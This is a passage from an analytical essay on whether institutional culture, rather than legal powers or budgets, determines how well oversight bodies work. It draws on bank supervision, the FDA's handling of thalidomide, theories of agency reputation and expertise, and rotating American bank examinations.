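# Does institutional culture decide whether AI oversight bodies work?

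## Oversight bodies, organisational culture and the claim to be tested

An oversight body is a public organisation whose job is to find the risks in an activity and to act on them, or to advise those who can. Nuclear inspectorates and bank examiners are old examples. Governments have relied on three kinds of body to oversee artificial intelligence. Data protection authorities enforce privacy law. Financial supervisors monitor how banks and insurers operate, including their use of AI. Governments began founding the third kind, AI institutes, in 2023 to test the most capable models.

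Some oversight bodies catch problems early, while others learn about them from the press. The usual explanations are legal powers, money and political support. A different explanation is organisational culture, meaning what staff think their job is, whose good opinion they want to keep, and whether the people who understand the subject stay. The strongest version of this claim is that culture decides whether an oversight body works more than its statute or budget. Testing it requires clear definitions, because "culture" and "works" can each mean several things.

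### What the bodies do

Data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Every member state must have at least one independent authority, and the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *GDPR in practice* (2024) describes these authorities as the key enforcers of the right to data protection. They can investigate and audit companies, as the legal information service DataGuidance notes, and they can also fine them or order them to stop using data. Their powers extend to AI because developers train models on personal data and users type in more of it. Schütz (2022), in *Data Protection Authorities under the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, notes that most regulators exist to correct market failures, whereas these authorities protect a fundamental right and oversee the state as well as companies.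 The state also funds most of them, so they often have to police the body that pays for them.

Financial supervisors have wider powers and much deeper access. In *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness*, a literature review for the Basel Committee of banking supervisors, Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) carefully distinguish supervision from regulation. Regulators write the rules, while supervisors monitor firms and step in when needed, sometimes before a firm has broken any rule. Supervisors inspect banks on site, rate them, run stress tests (simulations of a severe downturn), demand extra capital and impose sanctions. Andrea Enria, who headed banking supervision at the European Central Bank from 2019 to 2023, said in a speech published by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that supervisors read board minutes, sit in on board meetings, interview managers and use information from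 whistleblowers. Many supervisors get their funding from levies on the firms they supervise or from a central bank's own income, so they avoid an annual fight over the state budget.

Most AI institutes have neither legal powers over developers nor guaranteed access to their models. They mainly do research and test models before public release, and they usually depend on a government department for money. The British institute has no legislative basis, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance. It therefore sees only as much of an unreleased model as the developer agrees to show. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021), an essay on designing AI governance bodies, treats this as a basic design choice between relying on the goodwill of those being investigated and having the legal power to demand internal documents. The essay also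 separates investigators, which check whether firms obey, from analysers, which gather and interpret information. Data protection authorities are investigators, while the AI institutes are closer to analysers. The European AI Office is the exception, because it shares enforcement of the EU's AI Act with the rest of the European Commission and national authorities.

### Culture, identity, reputation and expertise

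Organisational culture means the shared assumptions in an organisation about what its main task is and how people should do it. The idea owes much to the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that each agency builds its own culture around its critical tasks. Enria, for example, found that bank supervisors tend to doubt their leaders' promise to protect anyone who makes a wrong call in good faith, so they pass hard decisions up the hierarchy and the decisions arrive late. A researcher could look for that assumption when no bank is in trouble, by asking staff anonymously what happens to a colleague whose honest judgement turns out to be wrong.

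Badev and colleagues define supervisory culture as the collective values, beliefs, attitudes and behaviours that shape how supervisors do their work. If culture includes behaviour, a supervisor who hesitates has a hesitant culture by definition, so the culture cannot explain the hesitation. The narrower definition, which limits culture to assumptions, avoids this circularity.

An agency may also hold more than one culture. In The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), Donald Kettl recalls Wilson's division of agencies into operators on the front line, managers in the middle and executives at the top, each with their own view of the job. Kettl applies this division to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at a NASA contractor warned that cold weather could make the rocket seals fail. A NASA launch manager rejected the warning,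 and the executives who gave the order to launch never heard it.

Agency identity is narrower than culture. It is the staff's shared view of what kind of organisation they work for. Enria insists that supervisors are "not simply policemen", and points to a chart by Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta that has the police officer at one extreme and the management consultant at the other. An agency's identity shows in its job advertisements, the professions it hires from and the training it pays for. If an institute recruits machine learning researchers and lets them publish, its staff probably think of it as a laboratory, whatever ministers call it.

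An agency's reputation depends on what people outside it believe. Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by multiple audiences. For an oversight body, the most important beliefs concern its competence, expertise, fairness and values. Central banks, for example, value their reputation and dislike losing in court, Enria observes, so they may hold back harsh measures until a bank has blatantly broken a rule. Researchers can measure reputation through surveys of judges, legislators and firms, or through press coverage, provided they collect this evidence before any scandal. Scholars developed a separate theory of how reputation shapes an agency's behaviour by studying the US Food and Drug Administration.

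Expertise retention means keeping skilled staff, and what they know, long enough for the organisation to use it. The Dutch central bank set up a team of organisational psychologists to study how bank boards behave, and the team now supports the European Central Bank's reviews too. If its members left, most of their skill would be lost, even with the manuals they left behind. Personnel records show retention directly, through turnover, length of service and the time a post stays empty. Long service in an agency differs from a long posting to one firm, though. Badev and colleagues cite the worry that examiners who stay with the same bank for years come to assume that its controls are fine.

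All four can be tracked in advance, but few people do it. Badev and colleagues found that research on supervisors' own culture is thin and offers more cases of bad culture contributing to a bank failure than of good culture preventing one. We would expect this imbalance whether or not the theory is right, because investigators look for a bad culture after a collapse, and nobody commissions a review of an agency where nothing happened.

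### Detection and action

"Works" here covers both detection and action. Detection is finding a risk or breach before it causes harm or others expose it. Action is a step that changes what the overseen firm does, such as an order, a fine, a lower rating or a fix that the firm makes at the body's request. Badev and colleagues make a similar distinction in their definition of effective supervision, which requires supervisors to assess risks, identify shortcomings and make sure that banks fix them, so supervision fails if any of these steps fails.

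*Good Supervision* (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), summarises the official reviews of the American bank failures of March 2023. According to those reviews, supervisors had identified several of the relevant weaknesses but did not escalate fast enough and left much of the repair to the banks' discretion. The supervisors did not obviously lack formal powers, since the last full IMF assessment had rated the United States "largely compliant" with the international principle on supervisors' responsibilities, objectives and powers. But the reviews also blamed a recent loosening of the rules and, in at least one case, a shortage of resources, so the failures are not clear evidence that culture was decisive.

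The British AI institute could end up in the same position for the opposite reason. If its testers find a dangerous capability, they cannot legally make the developer hold the model back. They can ask, and a fix made at their request counts as action, but a refusal would not be evidence about the testers' culture. When a body sees a problem and the firm carries on, timid staff or a weak statute could explain it, so one has to know what the body had the power to do.

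### Three versions of the claim

The weak version holds that culture matters: it makes some difference to what an oversight body detects or does. Wilson and Enria both hold it, and so in effect do most people who have worked in an agency. Dahlgren and Lawrence (2025), in *Supervisory Standards and the Slow Rise of Culture*, complain that international standards have concentrated on structure and independence since the 1990s and treated culture as a second-order concern. (Their publisher, Starling, has a commercial interest in culture.)

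The ranking version of the claim is that culture matters more than powers, money and political backing. People often repeat it, but it is surprisingly hard to find a careful writer who states it outright. Enria comes closest when he argues that undermining supervisors' judgement would endanger financial stability more than outright deregulation would, since banks can get round rules more easily than they can dismiss a good supervisor's assessment. But he is ranking supervision above the rulebook for banks, not culture above a supervisor's own powers. In the same speech he asks for legally binding measures and for capital add-ons, the extra capital that a supervisor can require of a risky bank.

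The predictive version holds that if someone measures culture beforehand, the measurement forecasts results. The closest attempt is by Carretta, Farina and colleagues (2015), in *Don't stand so close to me*. They analysed the words in public speeches by the heads of national supervisory authorities, sorted the authorities along six cultural dimensions, and compared the results with the stability of banks in 15 EU countries between 1999 and 2011. The measure of stability was the z-score, commonly written as

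z = (equity/assets + return on assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

which gives roughly the number of standard deviations by which a bank's returns would have to fall to wipe out its capital. Banks were safer where supervisors' language stressed collective outcomes, such as the stability of the whole system, and where it favoured clear and detailed rules. They were riskier where the language suggested inflexible supervision.

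That is evidence of a link, and the measure does not require knowing which banks failed. But it does not show that culture decides whether supervision works. Speeches show what the head of an agency wants outsiders to hear, which may reflect reputation management more than what examiners assume in their work. A z-score measures a bank's health, which may have nothing to do with what its supervisor detected or did. In *Risk culture and banking supervision*, Carretta, Farina and Schwizer (2017) again applied text analysis to official speeches and found that European supervisors' risk cultures differed but were converging.

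### The rival explanations

Many writers start from law, resources or politics rather than culture. The IMF makes the most systematic case. Its staff argued in 2010 that good supervision needs both the ability and the will to act. Adrian and colleagues trace that will, which sounds like culture, to a clear mandate, operational independence, accountability, skilled staff, and sound relations with the industry and with bank boards. Legislatures supply several of these. Supervisors have good reason to hesitate if a bank can sue them personally or a minister can dismiss them, and a better statute would remedy that.

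The data behind this view come from 60 country assessments between 2012 and mid-2023. Countries did worst on the principle that covers independence, accountability, resources and legal protection. About a third of the jurisdictions had meaningful weaknesses in their framework for corrective action, and assessors found delayed action in a fifth. Countries that did better on powers and independence tended to have less fragile banks. This is an association across countries, and those with independent supervisors may well differ in other ways, including culture. The ranking version has no comparable body of evidence.

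Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, say that mandates and budgets determine whether governments can carry out their commitments, though their framework scores policies as written and does not estimate enforcement success. In data protection, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021), framed the failure to act against large technology companies as a problem of enforcement capacity. Stix adds that oversight bodies need technical means, because a body that cannot run its own tests has to take the industry's word for what is possible.

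Capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates, is harder to classify because it has more than one cause. It fits the cultural explanation when officials come to share the industry's outlook, but supports a rival explanation when they act from self-interest, such as the hope of a job at a bank. Badev and colleagues call the evidence on revolving doors between regulators and banks mixed. Some supervisors do seem to have grown too familiar with their banks, yet bank risk fell after banks hired executives with regulatory experience. Institutional design is one proposed remedy, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on licensed private checkers of AI systems, warns that mandates without sound design leave oversight open to capture.

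Two more ordinary explanations remain, the individual official and the circumstances. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, studied how American bank examiners use their discretion in rating banks, and found that it can introduce harmful noise. If two examiners from the same agency would rate the same bank differently, agency-wide culture cannot explain the difference. Circumstances also matter because the same supervisor looks competent in a boom and inattentive in a crash.

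### What evidence would settle it

| Version | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: culture matters | Bodies with equal powers and similar budgets treat similar firms differently, and records from the time tie the difference to staff assumptions | The differences disappear once powers, money and political pressure are equal |
| Ranking: culture matters more than powers, money and political backing | Poorer bodies with weaker powers and assertive staff outperform rich, powerful and timid ones; a change in culture shifts results more than a new law or budget | New powers, money or political support transform results while staff assumptions stay the same |
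| Predictive: culture measured beforehand predicts results | Earlier culture scores forecast detection or action, and do so better than powers and budgets alone | Earlier scores forecast nothing, or add nothing to what powers and budgets already forecast |

Researchers cannot assign cultures to agencies at random, so they have to look for comparisons that approximate random assignment. Following one agency over time mixes the effects of a change in culture with those of whatever crisis prompted it. If researchers compare agencies under different laws, the laws could explain any difference between them. Comparing bodies that apply the same rules largely removes that explanation, so it is the strongest test available.

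American banking is the best setting for testing the claim, because a legal rotation sends federal and state supervisors to the same bank at fixed intervals. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation. Rotation also removes a bias that arises because troubled banks attract strict supervision, which would make strictness look like a cause of failure in a naive comparison. *Supervising Failing banks* (2026), a set of research slides on the 2008 financial crisis, uses examiner rotation for this reason, since it makes a bank's early assignment to a stricter or more lenient examiner close to random.

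Even so, comparing supervisors who apply the same rules does not isolate the effect of culture. Agarwal and colleagues traced the gap between state and federal supervisors to how much each cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and money. Concern for the local economy could be a shared assumption about the job or a response to political incentives, and staff and money are resources rather than culture. The comparison can show that something other than the law affects supervision, but to show that it is culture, a researcher also needs a separate measure of culture, preferably an early one, and bodies with similar budgets and political masters.

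European data protection authorities come reasonably close to meeting the first condition, since they enforce the same regulation, though they have different budgets and different companies based in their countries. The AI institutes do not meet it. The British institute has no statute, the European AI Office enforces one, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law for an institute to enforce. Any of the rival explanations could therefore account for a difference in their results.

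## The US Food and Drug Administration and the theory of agency reputation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In 1960 a few of its scientists delayed approval of thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, and the episode made the agency famous. Political scientists have since used the FDA to argue that the habits of an agency's staff and its reputation with outsiders explain more of its power than its statute does. The thalidomide case shows what the staff could and could not do under the old law, before Congress strengthened it.

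### How the FDA held up thalidomide

The law in force in 1960 was passed after an earlier disaster. In 1937 a company sold an anti-infective drug dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test the product first. The Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required companies to prove that a drug was safe before selling it, as the agency's historian John Swann explains in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. They did not have to prove that it worked. One weakness of the Act was that a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not act on its application within 60 days.

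In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a German-developed drug that patients in dozens of countries were already taking. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency about a month earlier. She was one of only seven full-time physicians reviewing drug applications, according to Capital & Main. She worked with a chemist, Lee Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts that the three belonged to separate departments and that Kelsey admitted they were "not much of a team".

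The reviewers judged the application incomplete. Much of the clinical evidence was doctors' testimonials, and Merrell had supplied no data on chronic toxicity, which Kelsey thought essential for a sedative. She sent the application back within the 60 days, which prevented automatic approval. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that some users had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful nerve condition. She then asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy, a request prompted by her wartime research on whether drugs cross the placenta.

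Merrell complained to her superior and threatened to go to the head of the agency, but Swann says her colleagues and superiors supported her fully. Late in 1961, two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, independently linked thalidomide to clusters of babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its American application the following March. Worldwide, the drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects and an unknown number of stillbirths.

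FDA reviewers kept thalidomide off the US market without discovering that it harms a fetus. They noticed that nobody had shown the drug to be safe, and they asked about its effects in pregnancy before anyone had published the answer. Their doubts were enough because the 1938 Act put the burden of proof on the company. Most oversight bodies, by contrast, have to prove that something is wrong before they can stop it.

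But the Act barely covered clinical trials, and here the FDA failed. Over 1,000 American doctors had received thalidomide, while the FDA believed that a few dozen clinicians were testing it. The doctors gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including more than 600 pregnant women. According to the Kingston Frontenac Public Library's summary of Jennifer Vanderbes's book, she found that Merrell had sent out millions of pills under the guise of trials. The FDA's historian counts about 17 affected newborns in the United States, around ten of them from this supposed research.

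The same agency with the same staff therefore stopped the sale of thalidomide but missed its distribution to doctors. The obvious difference was the law, which gave the agency more power over sales than over distribution. Culture may also have contributed to the failure, since a more suspicious agency might have asked Merrell how many doctors had the pills. Still, the contrast is some evidence against the view that culture matters more than formal powers.

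### Carpenter's argument about reputation

Congress was already considering stronger drug laws. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings since 1959, mainly about prices, but the industry and the American Medical Association opposed his bill and the White House did not support it. The press paid little attention to thalidomide in the spring of 1962. Kefauver's staff then leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post, which put it on the front page in July. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August and signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October.

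The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They gave the FDA more control over clinical trials, wider powers of inspection and authority over prescription drug advertising. They also ended automatic approval and required researchers to obtain patients' informed consent.

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA's regulation of medicines, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress shaped how the public understood the crisis, as they had in 1937, and that the tragedy alone did not produce the law. According to *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former FDA official's review in Asterisk, the book's thesis is that the FDA became powerful by cultivating its reputation with the public, Congress, scientists and the drug industry.

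Carpenter distinguishes three kinds of power. Directive power lets the FDA order a company to do something, such as recall a product. Gatekeeping power lets it keep a drug off the market. Conceptual power lets it define the terms everyone else uses, such as what counts as an effective drug or a proper trial. No statute grants conceptual power explicitly. The 1962 law required evidence of effectiveness, but the FDA worked out what that meant in practice and made randomised controlled trials the standard.

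Some of these habits predated the law. Before 1962 the FDA had no explicit power to ask about effectiveness, but it did so in selected cases by deciding that a drug could not be safe unless it was also effective. This is the best evidence for Carpenter's claim that practice can precede the statute.

The order of events limits the claim, however. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette, in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), that Kelsey's refusal was the most vivid event in building the agency's reputation with the public. A reputation that grew out of the refusal cannot have caused it, though the reviewers' habits might have, along with whatever standing the FDA had earned since 1938. Reputation better explains the new law that followed and the willingness of courts and companies to accept the FDA's reading of it. Carpenter's theory is largely about how an agency acquires powers and gets others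 to respect them, so it gives little support to the idea that powers matter less than culture.

He divides reputation into four dimensions on which outsiders judge an agency. Performance is whether the agency gets its decisions right, and technique is whether it has the skill and methods to do so. The moral dimension covers compassion for the people affected and freedom from industry influence. Procedure is whether officials follow the accepted rules. In *Taking Stock*, a review of research on how agencies communicate, Maor adds that agencies have to choose which dimension to stress because their audiences want different things.

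The FDA faced such a choice in the 1980s. Drug companies and economists had complained for years that American patients got new drugs later than Europeans did, but the agency changed little. Then people with AIDS and cancer accused it of keeping medicines from the dying. The FDA widened access to experimental drugs and began to accept evidence that could be gathered faster. Carpenter thinks the patients succeeded where the economists had failed because they threatened the agency's moral reputation.

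### One reviewer's judgement, or luck

The thalidomide case may be weak evidence that agency culture matters, because so much depended on Kelsey. She knew that a drug could affect a mother and her unborn child differently. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* says she had also learned which doctors repeatedly put their names to weak studies, from her editorial work for a medical journal. Her timing was lucky too. Thalidomide was only her second application, so she had no backlog, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Woman Who Stood Between America and Epidemic Birth Defects*. Kelsey recalled that at least one drug had reached the market only because the 60-day review period ran out.

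Carpenter argues that Kelsey was typical. According to Jotwell, he found the same rigour and tenacity in many other FDA officials. Her superiors' support is evidence for this view, since they could have overruled her. But she had been at the agency for only a month, which is hardly long enough for it to have shaped her. Her former professor had recruited her to the FDA, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, so if culture played a part, it did so mainly through hiring.

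Other evidence suggests that the FDA of 1960 was less rigorous than its reputation implies. WETA notes that reviewers often approved weak applications. Kelsey got help from Barbara Moulton, a former FDA reviewer who appears in Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* Moulton had resigned and told Kefauver's subcommittee that the agency was too close to the companies it regulated.

The most informative comparison with thalidomide is MER/29, a cholesterol drug that Merrell also made. The FDA let the company sell it in 1960, over the objections of one of its own pharmacologists, and Merrell withdrew it in 1962 after patients developed cataracts. The agency, the company and the law were the same in both cases, so none of them can explain why the FDA allowed one drug and not the other. The difference probably came from the individual reviewers and the evidence they had. The disagreement among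 officials is consistent with what Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive in *Science and Politics FDA*, that outsiders wrongly see the FDA as a monolith.

### How staff come to share a mission

Reputation concerns how outsiders see an agency. An older line of research examines why an agency's staff come to see their job in the same way, and how that affects their work.

In *The Forest Ranger* (1960), Herbert Kaufman asked why US Forest Service rangers followed national policy even though they worked far from headquarters, among ranchers and loggers who wanted favours from them. Part of his answer was that the Service controlled rangers through detailed manuals, district inspections and mandatory work diaries. The other part was that rangers identified with the Service. It hired people who already wanted to be foresters, promoted from within and moved rangers often, so that they became attached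 to the Service rather than to a town. They then tended to make the decisions headquarters would have made, without being told.

Kaufman's rangers show how identity can protect an oversight body against capture, but identity is hard to separate from management in their case because the Service used both at once. Frequent transfers, for example, are a personnel rule that any legislature or manager could copy.

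Philip Selznick argued more broadly in 1957 that an organisation becomes an institution when it is "infused with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand", meaning that people value it for its own sake. Boin, Fahy and 't Hart, in *Guardians of Public Value*, derive three tests of an institution from his work: it has a distinct identity and a competence that others lack, outsiders trust it, and it can adapt without losing its purpose. Its leaders have to define the mission, find staff who believe in that mission and keep the support of the outsiders the institution depends on.

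Boin and colleagues illustrate the theory with twelve organisations, including the BBC and Australia's competition regulator. They chose the cases for teaching, and all twelve organisations had been successful for long periods, so the cases cannot show whether failed organisations had equally strong identities. A strong identity also does not make an agency good. Boin and colleagues note that the Federal Bureau of Investigation meets Selznick's tests, even though in J. Edgar Hoover's later decades it engaged in practices that people now regard as questionable or illegal.

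James Q. Wilson said that an agency has a sense of mission when its staff share and warmly endorse its culture. Managers can then rely less on rules and supervision. But he also warned that staff give less energy to tasks outside the culture and resist new tasks that seem incompatible with it.

The FDA's record on drugs it has already approved looks like an example. The agency built its prestige by examining drugs before they went on sale. In 2004 critics attacked it for reacting slowly to mounting evidence that Vioxx, a painkiller it had approved, caused heart attacks and strokes. Wilson's theory would predict this, since the FDA's fame did not come from checking drugs already on the market. The law offers an equally good explanation because, as with thalidomide, the agency was weakest where it had the least formal power. At the time it had to negotiate with companies over changes to a drug's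 label. Congress later gave it the power to dictate the wording and to require further trials after approval.

### What agencies do to protect a reputation

If reputation drives behaviour, an agency should react differently depending on which part of its reputation is under threat. In *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence*, Maor, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom (2013) tested this on Israel's banking supervisor. They used quantitative content analysis of its responses to publicly expressed opinions about its work between 1998 and mid-2009 to see when it replied and when it kept quiet.

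The supervisor tended to stay silent on subjects where it already had a strong reputation and on those outside its jurisdiction. It answered opinions about core parts of its job where its reputation was weaker or still developing. A follow-up covering 1996 to 2012, *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication* (Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2015), examined the content of the replies. The supervisor was more likely to admit a problem when critics called it too lenient, though it mostly blamed someone else. It tended to deny claims that it was too strict.

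These findings are good evidence that the supervisor managed its reputation deliberately. They come from a single agency, though, and concern its public statements rather than its actions toward banks. An agency can communicate well and still supervise poorly. In 2019 an Israeli parliamentary inquiry called this supervisor a "captive regulator" that failed to deter the banks, Lincoln Daily News reported. The Bank of Israel replied in its *Reaction to the publication of the report of the parliamentary inquiry* that depositors' money had stayed safe through a global financial crisis.

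Reputation may also affect an agency's scientific conclusions, which would matter more. In *Organizational reputation and risk regulation* (2018), Rimkutė compared how two agencies assessed bisphenol A, a chemical used in food packaging. The French agency, ANSES, concluded in 2011 that exposure during pregnancy could endanger the fetus under certain conditions. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded in 2015 that current exposure posed no health risk to anyone, including unborn children. Both agencies had strong scientific staff and faced the same uncertainties.

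Rimkutė used interviews, direct observation and documents to explain the difference. She argues that a risk assessor has two reputations to protect, one as a guardian of public health and one as a scientific expert. An agency emphasises protecting public health when powerful audiences agree on what they want, because the greatest danger is then to look unresponsive. It puts scientific rigour first when criticism of its science is the greater danger. On her account, ANSES acted as a guardian and EFSA as an expert.

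Roger Genet, the head of ANSES, rejected this in a letter to the journal, *Regarding the publication of Dovilé Rimkute, 'Organizational reputation and risk regulation'* (Genet, 2019). He said that Rimkute had relied on a 2011 press file instead of his agency's full reports. He added that independent experts had written those reports without any prior leaning towards protection, and that a 2013 report had estimated people's exposure in detail. Genet was defending his agency's reputation, as the theory would predict, but his complaint about the evidence is serious. With only two agencies to compare, it is also hard to rule out other explanations, such as the different questions their governments put to them.

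In 2023, however, EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000 and concluded that the chemical was a health concern after all. Concern for reputation can lead an agency to detect a real risk, and if ANSES did lean towards caution to protect its image, the public benefited.

Reputation can also make an agency slow. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about 15 years, argues this in *Drug Kingpin*, his review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology. A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a useful one. Approving a harmful drug brings newspaper stories and congressional hearings, and may end the reviewer's career. Delaying a useful one usually passes unnoticed, because the patients who would have benefited do not know it. Miller concludes that officials who want to look good will delay too much. The AIDS protests lend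 his argument some support, since the FDA moved faster once the victims of delay became visible.

There is some systematic evidence that threats to their reputation make agencies more rigid. Boon, Wynen and Verhoest (2023), in *Do reputational threats influence the rigidity of US agencies?*, followed 34 American federal agencies from 1998 to 2010. Their statistical method took into account that rigid agencies tend to stay rigid and may attract criticism because of it. When an agency's reputation worsened, it became more rigid, giving staff less involvement, flexibility and room to innovate. The same happened when its reputation fluctuated, even if the overall trend was good. The researchers suggest that managers under threat centralise decisions and listen less to those below them. That would be dangerous for an oversight body, because junior staff are often the first to notice a problem.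 But the study measured the climate inside agencies, and did not test whether they found or fixed fewer problems.

Deadlines and money also changed the FDA's behaviour. In 1992 the agency began to charge companies fees to fund quicker reviews. Carpenter later found that approvals bunched up around its review deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline probably had more safety problems afterwards, according to the summary in Scholars Strategy Network's *Daniel Carpenter*. But the number of staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, and the FDA became the fastest agency in the world at reviewing drugs. The reviewer in Asterisk credits the fees for much of this improvement, and considers the recent FDA far better than the one that the world admired in the 1970s. Public opinion moved the other way, so reputation is evidently a poor measure of how well an agency works. The share of Americans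 who thought that the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006.

### Who learns the job, and who stays

An oversight body needs experts, and expertise takes years to build. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) use a mathematical model to ask why an official would make the effort to acquire it. Much of what officials learn, such as how an agency's records work or how its rules apply in difficult cases, is worth little to other employers. So an official who loses the job, or never gets to use the knowledge, has wasted the effort.

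The model covers two periods and has two players, a legislature and an official. The official is either a "zealot", who cares about policy, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay. In the first period the official decides whether to become an expert, at a personal cost, and then whether to stay for the second. The legislature decides how much discretion to grant, meaning how far the official may move policy from the legislature's preferred setting. Because jobs outside government pay more, slackers always leave and never become experts.

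A zealot who has become an expert compares the policy she would make with the policy her replacement would make. She stays if

V(expert, D₂) − [q × V(expert, D₁) + (1 − q) × V(novice, D₁)] > w − r

Here V is how much she values the resulting policy, D₂ is the discretion she would have if she stayed, and D₁ is the discretion a newcomer would have. The chance that the newcomer is a zealot, who would also become an expert, is q. The outside wage is w and the government wage is r.

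In an example with invented numbers, the legislature wants a policy outcome of 0 and the official wants 2. Events push the outcome up or down by 6, with equal probability. If she cannot predict which, the outcome will on average be 6 away from what she wants. If she has the expertise to predict events, and the law lets her move policy by up to 6 in either direction, she can offset most of their effect. When events push up by 6, she sets policy at −4 and gets exactly 2. When they push down by 6, she would like to set policy at 8 but can only set it at 6, so she gets 0, which is 2 away. Her average distance is now 1, so expertise combined with discretion is worth 5 to her in each period. The legislature also gains, because the average distance from its own goal falls from 6 to 1.

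If one newcomer in five is a zealot, and newcomers have the same discretion, the average policy distance would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5 if she left. If she stays, the distance remains 1, a gain of 4. She compares that gain with the extra pay she could earn elsewhere, measured in the same units.

| Situation | Policy gain from staying | Extra pay outside | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One newcomer in five is a zealot | 4 | 1 | Stay |
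| Outside pay rises | 4 | 5 | Leave |
| Every newcomer is a zealot | 0 | 1 | Leave |
| The legislature removes all discretion | 0 | 1 | Leave |

When every newcomer is a zealot, an official can take the better-paid job and trust someone else to do the work. An official without discretion gains nothing from her knowledge, because policy is the same whether or not she has it.

Job security affects whether she chooses to become an expert. Suppose doing so costs her 7. She gains 5 in the first period and, if she keeps her job, another 3 in the second, which is the policy gain of 4 minus the extra pay of 1 that she gives up. If her probability of keeping the job is p, learning is worthwhile when 5 + 3p > 7, so p must be above two thirds. At a probability of one half she would not learn, even though she cares about the policy as much as before.

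Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature in this position can have one of two civil services. In one, nobody becomes an expert and officials simply carry out instructions. In the other, the experts all have strong views about policy, and the legislature has to give them some freedom to act on those views. Neither has neutral experts, because a neutral official has no reason to become an expert.

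The model is theoretical, and the paper does not test it against data. If it is roughly right, though, it changes how one should read evidence about culture. An agency with secure jobs and wide discretion will end up full of committed experts with a strong sense of mission. Because the legislature created the conditions for that culture, an observer who credits the agency's success to culture alone would miss part of the cause. Culture and formal powers would then be two stages of one process instead of rival explanations.

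Events at the FDA in 2025 fit this account. The agency lost an estimated 15% of its employees to cuts, and its political leaders overruled staff decisions, so staff had less job security and less discretion at the same time. Many experienced officials then resigned. Low morale and seeing colleagues lose their jobs could explain the resignations just as well.

The model's results depend on expertise being worth more inside government than outside. Such expertise, like knowing how to fill in a government form, keeps officials in place. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extend the analysis to skills that private employers also want, and find that an agency then needs quite different policies on pay and promotion. The ability to test an AI model is one of these skills, since it can get an official a job at the company that built the model.

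## State and federal examiners rating the same American banks

One agency judged both thalidomide and MER/29. In American banking, two agencies take turns judging the same bank under the same rules. If their verdicts consistently differ, the rules and the choice of bank can't explain the difference.

### How the rotation works

Bank examiners visit a bank, review its loans and records, and question its managers. They give it a confidential score called a CAMELS rating, named after the six things they assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when asked) and sensitivity to market risk. They rate each of these, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. Supervisors regard banks rated 1 or 2 as sound. They examine banks rated 3 or worse more often and usually demand that those banks fix their problems. The rating also affects what a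 bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

A bank chartered, or licensed, by a state has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is either the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which is the central bank, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which protects depositors when a bank fails. The Riegle Act of 1994 led the state and federal agencies to take turns examining banks, so that a bank would not face two examinations a year. For a healthy bank, the examinations are 12 or 18 months apart, depending on its size.

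Agarwal and colleagues used the rotation to compare each bank with itself. They studied the ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010 with a model that amounts to

rating = bank's own average + effect of the quarter + β × federal + error

where "federal" is 1 if a federal agency led the examination and 0 if a state did. The bank's own average removes whatever is permanent about the bank, and the effect of the quarter removes whatever hit all banks at once, such as a national recession. A bank's condition does change between visits. But the calendar decides whose turn it is, so there is no reason for the bank to be in worse shape whenever federal examiners arrive.

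The estimate of β was 0.095, equivalent to federal examiners rating about one bank in ten a full notch worse than state examiners would have. This is a large difference because ratings seldom change. It is about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's rating over time. The gap also appears in a count of which examiners changed the ratings.

| Change in a bank's overall rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
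|---|---|---|
| Downgrade | 3,665 | 2,281 |
| Downgrade to 3 or worse | 1,886 | 844 |
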